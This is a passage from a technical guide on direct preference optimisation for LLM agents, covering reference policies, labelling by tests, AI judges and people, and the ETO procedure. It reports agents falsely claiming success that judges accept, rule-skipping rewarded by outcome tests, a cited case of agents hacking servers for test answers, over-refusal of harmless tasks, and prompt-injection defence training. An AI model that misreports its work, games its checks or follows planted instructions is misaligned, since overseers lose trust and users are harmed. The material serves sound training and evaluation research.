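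The experiments support a low or moderate β but don't establish an exact value. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter chat models. Their scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, generally improved as lower values of β weakened the constraint, up to a point.

β seems to matter less for web agents in at least one setting. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a stream of web tasks. Whenever the model failed a task and GPT-4o then solved it, they immediately updated the model on the two trajectories as a preference pair. On MiniWoB, a set of short tasks such as filling in forms, the model solved 39, 40, 39 and 42 of 125 tasks at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Differences this small could be noise. The researchers also reset the reference to the current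 model before every update, so all log-ratios started at zero each time. When the log-ratios are close to zero, β does little except scale the gradient.

### Starting without imitation

If a trainer skips SFT, the untuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference. Two experiments show that this can work very badly, but neither shows which of the two changes caused the poor results.

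When Chen and Yuille removed the SFT stage from their method, accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0.0% for both a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 90.9% and 76.5% for the full method. The outputs had drifted so far from the required format that the evaluator could not parse them as tool calls. The same Qwen model scored 45.2% with no training at all, so the training apparently destroyed its existing ability to produce that format. Because the outputs were unreadable, the zero scores don't measure the quality of the decisions behind them.

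The WebShop result from Song and colleagues is less extreme and easier to interpret. They let an untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt the shopping tasks several times, ranked its attempts by reward and trained it on the resulting pairs. Its average reward dropped from 17.9 to 12.5. They also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains the agent to imitate only its own successful attempts. RFT alone reached 48.4, and preference training afterwards raised this to 51.2. So the agent had to imitate good behaviour before comparisons helped, though that behaviour could be its own. Starting from demonstrations was still much better, at 63.1 after SFT and 67.4 after preference training.

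One likely reason is that the better of two poor attempts is still poor. The loss raises its probability relative to the other's, but the resulting behaviour need not resemble a competent purchase. By contrast, DPO improved Zhang and colleagues' agent, a general instruction-following model apparently not fine-tuned on demonstrations first, from 30 to 37.5 of 125 tasks on MiniWoB (an average over runs). But that agent could already complete some tasks, and the preferred attempt in every pair was a success by a much stronger model.

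Xiong and colleagues varied the amount of SFT for their 7-billion-parameter mathematics agent. After only 100 training steps of SFT, it solved 50.8% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and one round of DPO raised this to 57.8%. After three passes through the demonstrations, it solved 77.5%, and one round of DPO raised this to 81.5%. DPO helped the weaker model more, but only narrowed the gap between the two from 26.7 points to 23.7. After three rounds of DPO, the models given one, two and three passes of SFT scored 80.6%, 82.4% and 83.9%. Earlier work on chatbots had found a single pass best, so a trainer should test the number of passes for an agent rather than copy the number used for chatbots.

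The formula for the optimum explains why DPO cannot easily replace SFT. It multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a behaviour with a probability near zero stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with β. Xiong and colleagues found a matching pattern when they varied the number of attempts each model had at a problem. With few attempts, preference training increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer, but beyond about 16 attempts all the models did about equally well. Training had mostly increased the frequency of solutions that the SFT model could already find.

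SFT demonstrations can overlap with the preferred responses in the preference pairs. Rafailov et al. (2024) describe SFT on the preferred responses as common practice. The reference policy then assigns reasonable probability to the behaviour that DPO should strengthen, but this also means that moving away from the reference tends to lower the average probability of those responses.

### Freezing or refreshing the reference

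When training runs for several rounds, with new pairs each time, the trainer can keep the SFT model as the reference throughout or replace it with the latest policy after each round. If the reference stays fixed, β limits the policy's total departure from the SFT model, at least in theory, but if the reference is replaced, β limits only the departure in each round.

The difference is easy to calculate if every round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same. The first round multiplies each action's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second does the same to the result. After k rounds,

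π_k(a | s) is proportional to π_SFT(a | s) × exp(k × r(s, a) / β),

which is the optimum for a frozen reference with β divided by k. In the three-action example, five rounds at β = 0.5 with a refreshed reference lead to the same policy as a single round at 0.1. The probability of checking the size is then 0.995, and the KL divergence from the SFT model has risen from 0.34 after the first round to 1.18. Further rounds push that probability towards 1. Refreshing thus removes the limit on total drift, and the agent ends up maximising reward alone, as Xiong and colleagues point out.

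The comparison of the two choices ran for three rounds. In each round, the model attempted every problem 30 times, and each preference pair combined a correct attempt with an incorrect one.

| Reference | β | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Frozen | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Refreshed | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Refreshed | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Refreshed | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

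At the same β, refreshing the reference scored clearly higher than freezing it. But the gain may come from a looser penalty, since three refreshed rounds at β = 0.1 permit as much drift as a frozen reference at about 0.033, and the comparison does not include a frozen run at a value that low. The refreshed run at 0.5 is better evidence because, by the same calculation, it permits less total drift than the frozen run at 0.1, and it still scored higher. The calculation is only a rough guide here, because the answer checker gives unanimous labels, but the result suggests that refreshing does more than loosen the penalty. Refreshing returns every log-ratio to zero, so new pairs get their full weight again, whereas with a frozen reference, pairs that resemble ones the policy has already learned to rank get little weight.

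The score at 0.01 was low for a different reason. This penalty was the weakest and gave the largest improvement in the first round, but the model's attempts then became more alike, which left less to learn from in later rounds. Refreshing generally risks this loss of variety. Xiong and colleagues reduced it by taking a third of the attempts from the previous round's model. With this mixture the best setting scored 51.2% on MATH, compared with 49.5% when all attempts came from the current model.

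Letting a model drift from the SFT model is safer in mathematics with a reliable answer checker than in agent tasks with noisier rewards. Song and colleagues' results give reason for caution. They refreshed the reference each round but kept the same demonstrations as the preferred examples. Performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds, then declined from the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than after SFT. They attribute the decline to overfitting on a limited set of pairs. Without a comparison run that kept the reference frozen, we can't tell how much refreshing it contributed, but after a refresh no term in the loss pulls the policy back towards the SFT model.

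A frozen reference is therefore the safer default for one or two rounds, for noisy rewards, or for an agent that must keep abilities outside the training tasks. Xiong and colleagues, citing earlier work, expect a stronger penalty to protect such abilities, but their tests covered only mathematics. Refreshing the reference is worth trying when the reward is accurate and each round brings new attempts, using a held-out test to decide when to stop.

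A trainer can also use several references together. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) builds on a version in which the loss is a weighted sum of ordinary DPO losses, one for each reference, with weights that add up to one. In principle, a trainer could use both the SFT model and the latest policy as references for an agent. The loss would then include some penalty for moving away from either, but training would take more computation and the trainer would have another set of weights to choose.

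### Losses without a reference

Some losses, such as the early SLiC-HF, use no reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists SLiC-HF among the alternatives to DPO. It penalises the model until the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and it adds an SFT term on a good answer to keep the model close to where SFT left it.

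SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, divides each log-probability by the length of the text and uses the loss

L = −log σ( β × [mean log π(a⁺ | s) − mean log π(a⁻ | s)] − γ ),

where γ is a target margin. Averaging deals with the handicap of long texts, for which the reference policy otherwise corrects. It does not correct for other reasons why one text was more likely than another, such as a common phrase against a rare product name.

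ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne in the same year, merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Its loss is the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a multiple of

−log σ( log [odds(a⁺) / odds(a⁻)] ), where odds(a) = p(a) / (1 − p(a))

and p(a) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The SFT term takes over the job of keeping the model close to good behaviour.

Reference-free losses save the memory and computation that a second model needs. They also directly train the model to make the preferred action more likely than the rejected one, whereas the DPO loss can fall without this happening. But they don't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. In the returns policy example, a reference-free loss keeps a large weight on the first customer's pair until the model has overturned odds of 1:100, even if the only evidence is one doubtful label.

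Zhang and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on their web agent, using complete trajectories. SimPO solved an average of 44.5 of 125 MiniWoB tasks, against 37.5 for DPO. On TimeWarp, which has longer and more varied web tasks, SimPO solved 50 of 150, against 41 for DPO. SimPO also used a little over a third less training compute, partly because an agent that fails less often triggers fewer updates. When they kept only the most informative turns of each trajectory and queried GPT-4o more selectively, both methods solved 40.5 MiniWoB tasks, but SimPO still led on TimeWarp, 46 to 39.

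That is an advantage for SimPO in this setting. But DPO's reference moved with the model before every update, so DPO had no lasting anchor to the original model either. The two losses also used very different coefficients, 2.0 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO. The experiment doesn't compare SimPO with DPO using a frozen SFT reference, which is the choice most trainers face.

### Why the penalty is weaker than it looks

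Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, DPO's penalty covers only actions that appear in the pairs. Even for those actions, the reference has only an indirect effect. Write m for the log-ratio of the preferred action minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss for one pair is then

−β × σ(−βm) × [gradient of log π(a⁺ | s) − gradient of log π(a⁻ | s)].

The reference policy affects the update only through m, which changes only the weight σ(−βm). The reference can therefore slow the update on a pair but can't reverse it. Only a pair with the opposite label pushes the policy in the other direction.

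With a very small β, the reference hardly slows training. At Chen and Yuille's effective value of 0.001 for a 64-token action, m would have to reach 1,000 before the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.27, so their frozen reference can have had little influence on the updates. The restraint probably came mainly from an extra SFT term in the loss, which keeps the expert's actions likely. Removing that term but keeping the reference lowered accuracy on StableToolBench from 90.9% to 72.5% for the Qwen model and from 76.5% to 62.5% for the Gemma model.

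The problem is worse when the labels for a pair always agree, because the loss then keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) explains this. The loss for such a pair, −log σ(βm), reaches 0.01 at m = 9.2 if β is 0.5, and at m = 46 if β is 0.1. A larger β therefore reaches the same loss at a smaller m. But for any β, the loss approaches zero only as the probability of the rejected action goes to zero, however likely that action was under the reference policy.

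This affects noisy labels too. Suppose checking the size would win 73% of comparisons with buying now, but the dataset contains only one such comparison. Whichever action won it has then won 100% of the comparisons in the data. Such cases are common in agent datasets because the same pair of long trajectories rarely appears twice. But a network shares its parameters across pairs, so a conflicting label on a similar pair still provides some restraint.

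Azar and colleagues' reply is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

L = (m − 1/(2β))².

The loss is now lowest at a specific gap and rises if the policy goes past it. With β at 0.5, the target for m is 1, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred action by 2.7 and then stops. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, and the odds rise 148-fold. If the preferred action wins only a share p of the comparisons, the best m shrinks to (p − 1/2)/β, so an even split leaves the odds where the reference policy had them. β again determines where training ends, even when the labels are unanimous.

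IPO constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so both can still fall together while probability moves to actions outside the data. When labels are unanimous, it also sets the same target difference for every pair, whether the preferred attempt was far better or only slightly better.

In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far DPO moves the policy at least as much as β does. Xiong and colleagues saw their model's reasoning collapse after a few steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and got good results at less than half that rate. They tested the model every 50 steps, and the best version usually appeared between steps 150 and 600. A trainer can measure how far the policy has moved by letting it attempt fresh tasks and computing its KL divergence from the SFT model on those attempts, whichever model serves as the reference in the loss.

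## Deciding which behaviour counts as better

The theory behind DPO starts with people comparing two answers, but in most agent work a program computes the preference. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) is typical. Its agent, a 30-billion-parameter open model trained on 30,395 demonstrations, tries different decisions at the same point in a task, and a program checks how each attempt ends. If the results differ, the decision that led to the better one becomes the preferred half of a pair. These labels are easy to produce in bulk, but the policy learns whatever the program measures, including the program's mistakes.

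### Tests of the result

Once someone has written an environment's scoring rule or a test of the final result, labelling each attempt takes very little effort. Most of the work is in writing a separate check for every task, and the check covers only how the attempt ended.

A typical error is to reject a success that takes an unexpected form. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 attempts by web agents with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes the rules reported (the precision), but the rules recognised only 55.9% of the attempts the experts considered successful (the recall). In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An answer that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the bare name. If a trainer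 paired that answer with the bare name as the preferred answer, the agent would learn only a reply format.

The opposite error is to accept a success that the agent reached improperly. Xiong and colleagues note that a mathematics agent can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. It is worse when an agent succeeds by breaking a rule. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund without the identity check that company policy demands. The customer happens to be genuine, so the final database is correct. In another attempt, the agent checks the identity but then mistypes the amount. A test of the final database scores the first attempt higher, so training on this pair with DPO makes the agent more likely to skip the check. Strong agents can go much further. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent security incident at OpenAI as evidence that agents can hack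 third-party servers to get the answers to a test.

A pass-or-fail test also can't rank two failures, so some trainers add a tie-breaker. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* scores each attempt as

S = R − 0.05 × U/U_max − 0.05 × T/T_max,

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, U is the number of tool calls, T is the number of steps, and the maxima come from the group of attempts at the same question. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The penalties add up to at most 0.1, so a correct attempt always beats an incorrect one. If every attempt is correct, the pair teaches efficiency. But if every attempt fails, the same formula favours the agent that gave up soonest over one that kept searching and came close. A trainer can avoid this by dropping groups that contain no correct attempt.

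### Demonstrations as the preferred side

Song and colleagues trained WebShop agents on pairs in which the demonstration was preferred and the agent's own failed attempt was rejected. If the demonstrations are left over from SFT, the trainer only has to run the agent to build these pairs. Otherwise, the trainer also needs new demonstrations from an expert. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for a pool of 123,000 tasks, building pairs from newly sampled expert trajectories takes about 212 million tokens per round, while having an AI model score every step takes 141 million.

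Trainers can label trajectories by who produced them, preferring the expert's demonstration to the agent's attempt. This label is reliable if a test has confirmed that the demonstration succeeded and the attempt failed. Without that test, the typical error is rejecting an attempt that was just as good. For example, ScienceWorld's demonstrations always boil water on a stove, so a trainer who assumed they were better would penalise an agent that correctly used a campfire. Even when the label is correct, the expert's phrasing and habits differ from the agent's in irrelevant ways, so the loss can fall because the policy has learned to write like the expert.

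### Process reward models and AI judges

A process reward model scores single steps. People can rate the steps used to train it, but Xiong and colleagues also describe an automatic method, which runs the agent several times from the point just after a step and uses the share of successful runs as the step's score. With four runs per step, a fourteen-step task needs 56 partial rollouts for each attempt. The scores are also noisy. If the agent would succeed 30% of the time from a given point, all four runs fail in 24% of cases and the step scores zero. A variant gives the full score if any run succeeds, so a careless step can score as well as a sound one if the agent sometimes recovers from it.

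A cheaper option is to prompt a strong general model to judge a step, a whole attempt or a pair. An AI judge can notice a skipped identity check that a test of the database misses. But it usually also reads the agent's own account of the work, and its most typical error is to accept that account when it is false. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the task as done. In another task, the judge reported that the agent had bought a box of cereal when it had never completed the purchase.

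The most precise of the 12 judges in that study, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. On the same benchmark, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports a precision of 82.0% but a recall of only 47.8% for a judge based on OpenAI's later o4-mini model. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models on 931 attempts at smartphone tasks. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as people agreed with one another.

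The kind of error depended on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 attempts were successes that the methods marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the methods marked as successes.

Choosing the better of two attempts is the task closest to preference labelling, and judges often get it wrong. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,171 pairs of attempts by tool-using agents. The best judge chose correctly 70.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 85% on pairs about when to refuse a request, but 46% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks. Several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. They tended to choose unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer, and to count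 repeating a failed call unchanged as recovering from the error. The benchmark deliberately includes near misses, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably higher.

How well a judge assesses a single step depends on the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared judges with people on long desktop tasks, using a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. The best judge scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6. It scored 74.7 on whether a step made progress, against 94.1 for people, and 61.9 on whether the subgoal was feasible, against 91.6. *iPrefBench* (2026) found similarly high agreement on concrete questions, with its judge matching people on 95.7% of the explicit criteria it was given for phone tasks.

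Process reward models must estimate whether a step helped before the result is known, which is harder than judging it afterwards. It is safer to use their scores to find promising preference pairs, then confirm those pairs by testing the result. When Li, Zeng and colleagues skipped that confirmation, their agent scored 43.6% on text-only GAIA questions, compared with 49.5% when they included it.

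### Human comparison

People can judge things that are hard to put into a test, such as whether a customer would have minded an action, but agent trajectories take a long time to read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues needed more than 5,000 hours of work to label the steps of attempts at 305 tasks, and annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Running their most accurate AI judge on the whole set cost about 250 dollars. Comparing two whole attempts should take less time than labelling every step, but someone still has to read both carefully.

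Human labels are fairly consistent, though less so for complicated work. Wang, Hu and colleagues had two people choose the better attempt in a sample of the study's pairs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for refusals and 0.71 for complex planning. If the two people chose each side of a pair equally often, these values correspond to agreement on about 93% and 86% of pairs.

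Human annotators typically make mistakes because the evidence is incomplete or because they are tired when they read it. A screenshot may not show whether a setting was saved, so Lù and colleagues let their annotators inspect the environment itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that reviewers who only read another person's labels struggled to give complete feedback, so they had each reviewer label the attempt independently before seeing the other labels.

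### How a wrong label reaches the policy

The DPO loss treats every label as correct, so training on a pair labelled the wrong way round makes the worse behaviour more likely. Such pairs also gain influence as the policy improves, because the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels.

Random labelling errors do limited damage if the dataset contains many similar pairs, because the correctly labelled majority outweighs them. Systematic errors are more dangerous because no other pairs contradict them. For example, if a judge consistently prefers attempts with more tool calls, the policy learns to make more tool calls.

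Pairs of two failures are a more common problem than fully reversed pairs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the judge has a precision of 70% and a recall of 83%, about the same as the GPT-4o judge. The trainer randomly pairs accepted attempts with rejected ones. About 64% of the pairs then contain a real success and a real failure in the right order, 2% are reversed, 6% contain two successes, and 28% contain two failures. In these last pairs, the preferred attempt is a failure that the judge mistook for a success, often because the agent described it convincingly, so training on them teaches the policy to give plausible accounts of work it has not done.

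The problem gets worse on harder tasks. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge accepts the same share of failures as before, the judge's precision drops to about 38%, so most of the runs it labels successful are failures.

Wang, Gu and colleagues measured how label quality affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on simulated Android tasks with four sources of reward. They used GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task, so the results apply to DPO only by analogy.

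| Source of reward | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Agent's best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in test | 94.6 | 98.6 | 87.2 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2 | 86.9 | 93.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen judge | 88.8 | 80.2 | 93.6 | 39.9 |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The built-in test had an advantage because the researchers also used it to measure final success rates. The last two judges were equally accurate, but the one that accepted fewer failures produced the better agent. This fits the argument about convincing failures, but the difference disappeared on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared the agents' final versions instead of their best ones.

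### Teaching conduct

Success labels contain no information about when an agent should stop. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows this for SFT. A computer-use agent trained only on completing tasks solved 49.0% of a desktop benchmark but avoided just 6.7% of attacks in a safety test. After training that also included examples of refusing requests and handling risks, it solved 49.7% and avoided 66.3%. Preference pairs can also teach an agent when to refuse and how to handle risks, if the labels judge those behaviours.

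One application is defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or tool result, hoping the model will follow them. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs for inputs that contain such an instruction. The preferred response does what the user asked, and the rejected response follows the planted instruction. The way each response is produced determines its label, so nobody has to compare the two.

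After this training, simple attacks never succeeded on any of the five models tested. Stronger attacks, which use an algorithm to search for effective wording, had success rates mostly below 10%, less than a quarter of the rate for StruQ, an earlier defence that trained only on the desired responses. This comparison supports showing the model what to avoid as well as what to do. The models remained about as useful as before. The training used only two simple kinds of attack, so the defence generalised to others, but it may not stop attacks that the study did not test.

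These tests involved single responses to a text, not long agent tasks. Chen and colleagues later used an improved version of the method to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and report that it is more robust than existing industry defences, especially for agents. Labelling pairs for agents also requires a clear boundary between instructions and data. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, a pair that marks following them as the worse response is mislabelled.

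Declining a harmful task is harder to label by construction, because the harm may not be apparent until several steps in. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave their agents a refusal action alongside the ordinary tools. The agent made four attempts at each task. An AI judge then compared all six pairs of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one in each. An attempt's reward was mainly the number of comparisons it won, and training again used GRPO instead of DPO.

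After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 87% of harmful tasks, up from 74%, and its harm score on those tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Refusals of harmless tasks rose only from 13% to 15%. But the harm score varied considerably between runs, from 0.03 to 0.15 in six repetitions. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only 19% of harmless tasks after training, down from 43%, but it also refused fewer harmful ones (88% instead of 94%) and became more vulnerable to planted instructions. Training on a preference for "safer and more appropriate" behaviour can therefore make a cautious model less safe. The judge also measurably favoured one position in the comparison, and the policy inherited this bias.

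Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, used DPO to teach models to ask clarifying questions. For example, a user asking for a recipe might not mention being vegetarian. One model played the user, and GPT-4, which could see the user's profile, wrote an ideal answer. The model being trained held ten conversations for each combination of task and user. A frozen model then calculated how probable the ideal answer was after each conversation. The conversation that made it most probable was preferred over the one that made it least probable. Training alternated between SFT on the best conversations and DPO on the pairs, with separate losses for the questions and the final answer.

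GPT-4 preferred the final answers of the trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to those of the untrained model in 83.2% of comparisons. SFT on the best conversations alone reached 73.8%, and DPO without SFT reached 61.3%. The users were simulated, and the label measures only how much a conversation reveals about the ideal answer. It doesn't directly penalise taking up the user's time, so a conversation with a long series of tiresome questions could be labelled better if it revealed one more useful detail.

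### Checks before training

Labelling errors are much easier to find before training than to infer from a strange policy afterwards. A good start is to label a few hundred pairs with a second source and measure how often the two agree. Two sources that are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of pairs. Sources with the same weakness agree more often without being more accurate, so the second source should be of a different kind. For example, a trainer can compare labels from a test of the result with labels from a judge that doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The pairs on which they disagree often show what the errors have in common.

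Comparing several judges can also reveal one that agrees less with the others. *iOSWorld* (2026) rescored 128 human-checked attempts with five other judges. Agreement scores were between 0.74 and 0.90 for most pairs of judges, but between 0.53 and 0.74 for pairs that included GPT-5.4.

Several judges can also vote on whether an attempt succeeded. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' study, accepting an attempt when at least three of six methods voted for success gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. Many attempts that miss a strict threshold are still successes, so they shouldn't all be labelled failures. It is safer to use attempts with five or six votes as preferred examples and those with none or one as rejected examples, and to discard the rest.

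If a judge compares two attempts directly, the trainer should show it each pair in both orders and drop pairs where the verdict changes, because order can greatly affect the results. In Dou and Liu's evaluation, the model trained with DPO alone won 73.7% of comparisons in one order and 49.0% in the other.

Someone should also read a random sample by hand, looking at the final state before reading the agent's account of it. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and a sample of 100 with no errors is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. The sample should include enough long trajectories and enough of each kind of task, because judges' accuracy varies greatly with trajectory length and task type.

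The same reading can show how many pairs differ only in style, with both attempts taking equivalent actions and reaching the same result. A simple program can look for wider patterns by trying to predict the label from length, formatting and the number of tool calls. If it does much better than chance, the policy may be able to lower its loss through those features alone. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' pairs on refusals, the preferred attempts averaged 1,219 tokens and the rejected ones 2,233, including the shared context, although the lengths were nearly equal for most other tasks. A good refusal is naturally short, so such a pattern isn't always a fault. But a trainer who uses pairs like these should add some in which the longer attempt is better, or the agent may learn to stop early.

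## Building preference pairs from whole trajectories

The simplest preference pair for an agent is two complete attempts at the same task, with the better one preferred. The label usually comes from the environment's final score, and nobody has to decide which action made the difference. The main choice is where the two attempts come from. The experiments below all used small open models, nearly always on simulated tasks.

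### The ETO procedure

Later methods often use exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, as their baseline. It starts from an agent that has gone through SFT and repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent once on every training task.
2. Score each attempt with the environment's final reward.
3. Compare the attempt with the stored demonstration for that task. The one with the higher reward becomes the preferred trajectory and the other becomes the rejected one.
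4. Discard the pair if the rewards are equal, as they are when both succeed.
5. Freeze a copy of the current agent as the reference policy, then train the agent on the pairs with the DPO loss, adding up the log-ratios over each whole trajectory.
6. Return to the first step with the trained agent.

The demonstration is usually the preferred trajectory, but not always. For WebShop, the demonstrations included GPT-4 attempts with a reward above 0.7. If GPT-4 earned 0.75 on a task and the agent earns 1, the agent's attempt is preferred.

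There were 1,938 training tasks for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld and 3,321 for ALFWorld. SFT made three passes through the demonstrations at a learning rate of 0.00001. Each round of preference training made three passes through the pairs at a tenth of that rate, in batches of 32, with β at 0.1 on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. Rewards are on a scale of 100.

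| Test | Tasks | Reward after SFT | Reward after ETO | Success after SFT (%) | Success after ETO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar variations | 194 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 241 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 140 | 60.0 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 134 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

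ETO added only 9 successes on WebShop and 7 in ALFWorld's new rooms, and either gain could be due to chance. The overall result is more credible because performance improved on all five tests. On new ScienceWorld variations, such as boiling lead after training on water, ETO also raised the reward of Llama-2-13B by 11.0 points and that of Mistral-7B by 10.3. Llama-2-7B's success rate on these variations rose much less than its reward, so the reward gain probably came in large part from completing more subgoals.

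Further rounds made the agents worse, and on ALFWorld the agent was already below its SFT level after the second round. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and demonstrations. They add that ALFWorld's pass-or-fail reward gives the agent less to learn from than a graded score would.

The number of pairs also shrinks as the agent improves. If the ALFWorld agent did as well on its training tasks as in familiar test rooms, the first round would produce about 1,330 pairs and the second about 1,040. It probably did better on tasks it had already trained on, which would mean fewer pairs. Each round also reuses the demonstrations for tasks that still produce pairs, so by the end of the third round the agent could have trained on the same demonstration twelve times, including the three passes of SFT.

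### Good steps in failed attempts

A whole-trajectory pair has a single preference label covering many actions. The DPO gradient has the same form as for single actions, except that it sums over all the actions in each attempt and weights them equally. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every action in the preferred attempt and pushes down the probability of every action in the rejected one, including actions that had no effect on the outcome.

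Two WebShop attempts from Song and colleagues' paper illustrate the problem. The request was for a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. Before ETO, the agent searched for "hair growth treatment 3pc", opened a product costing 15.99 dollars and bought it without selecting the "3pcs" option, which earned a reward of 0.5. After ETO, it made the same search and opened the same product, but selected the option before buying and earned a reward of 1.

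Suppose a trainer made these two attempts into a pair. The searches and the reasoning before them match word for word, so they cancel in the loss. The agent was right to open the product both times, but it reasoned differently before doing so. The loss therefore makes this correct click less likely after the reasoning in the failed attempt. The reasoning in the successful attempt also mistakenly gives the price limit as 50 dollars. This did no harm because the product was so cheap, but training makes the misreading more likely. The failed attempt contains the same error in different words, which may offset the effect, but there would be no such offset if only the successful attempt had misread the limit.

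Such errors partly average out over many pairs. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and succeeds 30 times. It opens the right product in 50 attempts, and 25 of those succeed. The agent therefore opens the right product in 83% of the successes and 36% of the failures. If the trainer pairs successes with failures at random, 54% of the pairs contain this step only on the preferred side and 6% only on the rejected side. The remaining pairs contain it on both sides or neither, so training favours the step overall.

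In general, the difference between the two shares is

share of successes with the step − share of failures with the step = f × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p)),

where f is the share of all attempts that contain the step, q is the success rate of those attempts and p is the overall success rate. In the example, f is 0.5, q is 0.5 and p is 0.3, which gives 0.48. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, a step gets a net push upwards if attempts that contain it succeed more often than average.

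Steps that recover from a mistake do badly by this measure. Clicking back from the wrong product is correct, but attempts in which the agent has to do so succeed less often than average, so training lowers the click's probability overall. The click can still become more likely relative to buying the wrong product, because training lowers the probability of that purchase more. But the data must include attempts in which the agent bought the wrong product, and ETO's single attempt per task often won't include that purchase.

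Longer tasks make the problem worse. If a 50-step attempt fails because of one mistake, the loss also lowers the probability of the other 49 actions. The same step rarely recurs in identical words, so updates from different attempts can offset one another only if the model generalises across wordings. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as if it had gone wrong from the first action.

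### Choosing the preferred side

The averaging argument assumes that the same agent produced both attempts. In ETO, the preferred attempt is usually someone else's demonstration, so a good step that the demonstrator never takes can appear only on the rejected side. For example, if every demonstration boils water on a stove, and the agent boils it over a campfire but fails later, training on the pair makes the agent less likely to use a campfire, and no demonstration corrects this. If the preferred attempts were the agent's own successes, some of them might include the campfire.

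Demonstrations do have an advantage on hard tasks, because one failed attempt is enough to make a pair. With the agent's own attempts, the trainer needs at least one success and one failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts include both with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent solves a task 10% of the time, the chance of getting at least one pair is 47% with 6 attempts and 96% with 30. A task that the agent never solves produces no pairs.

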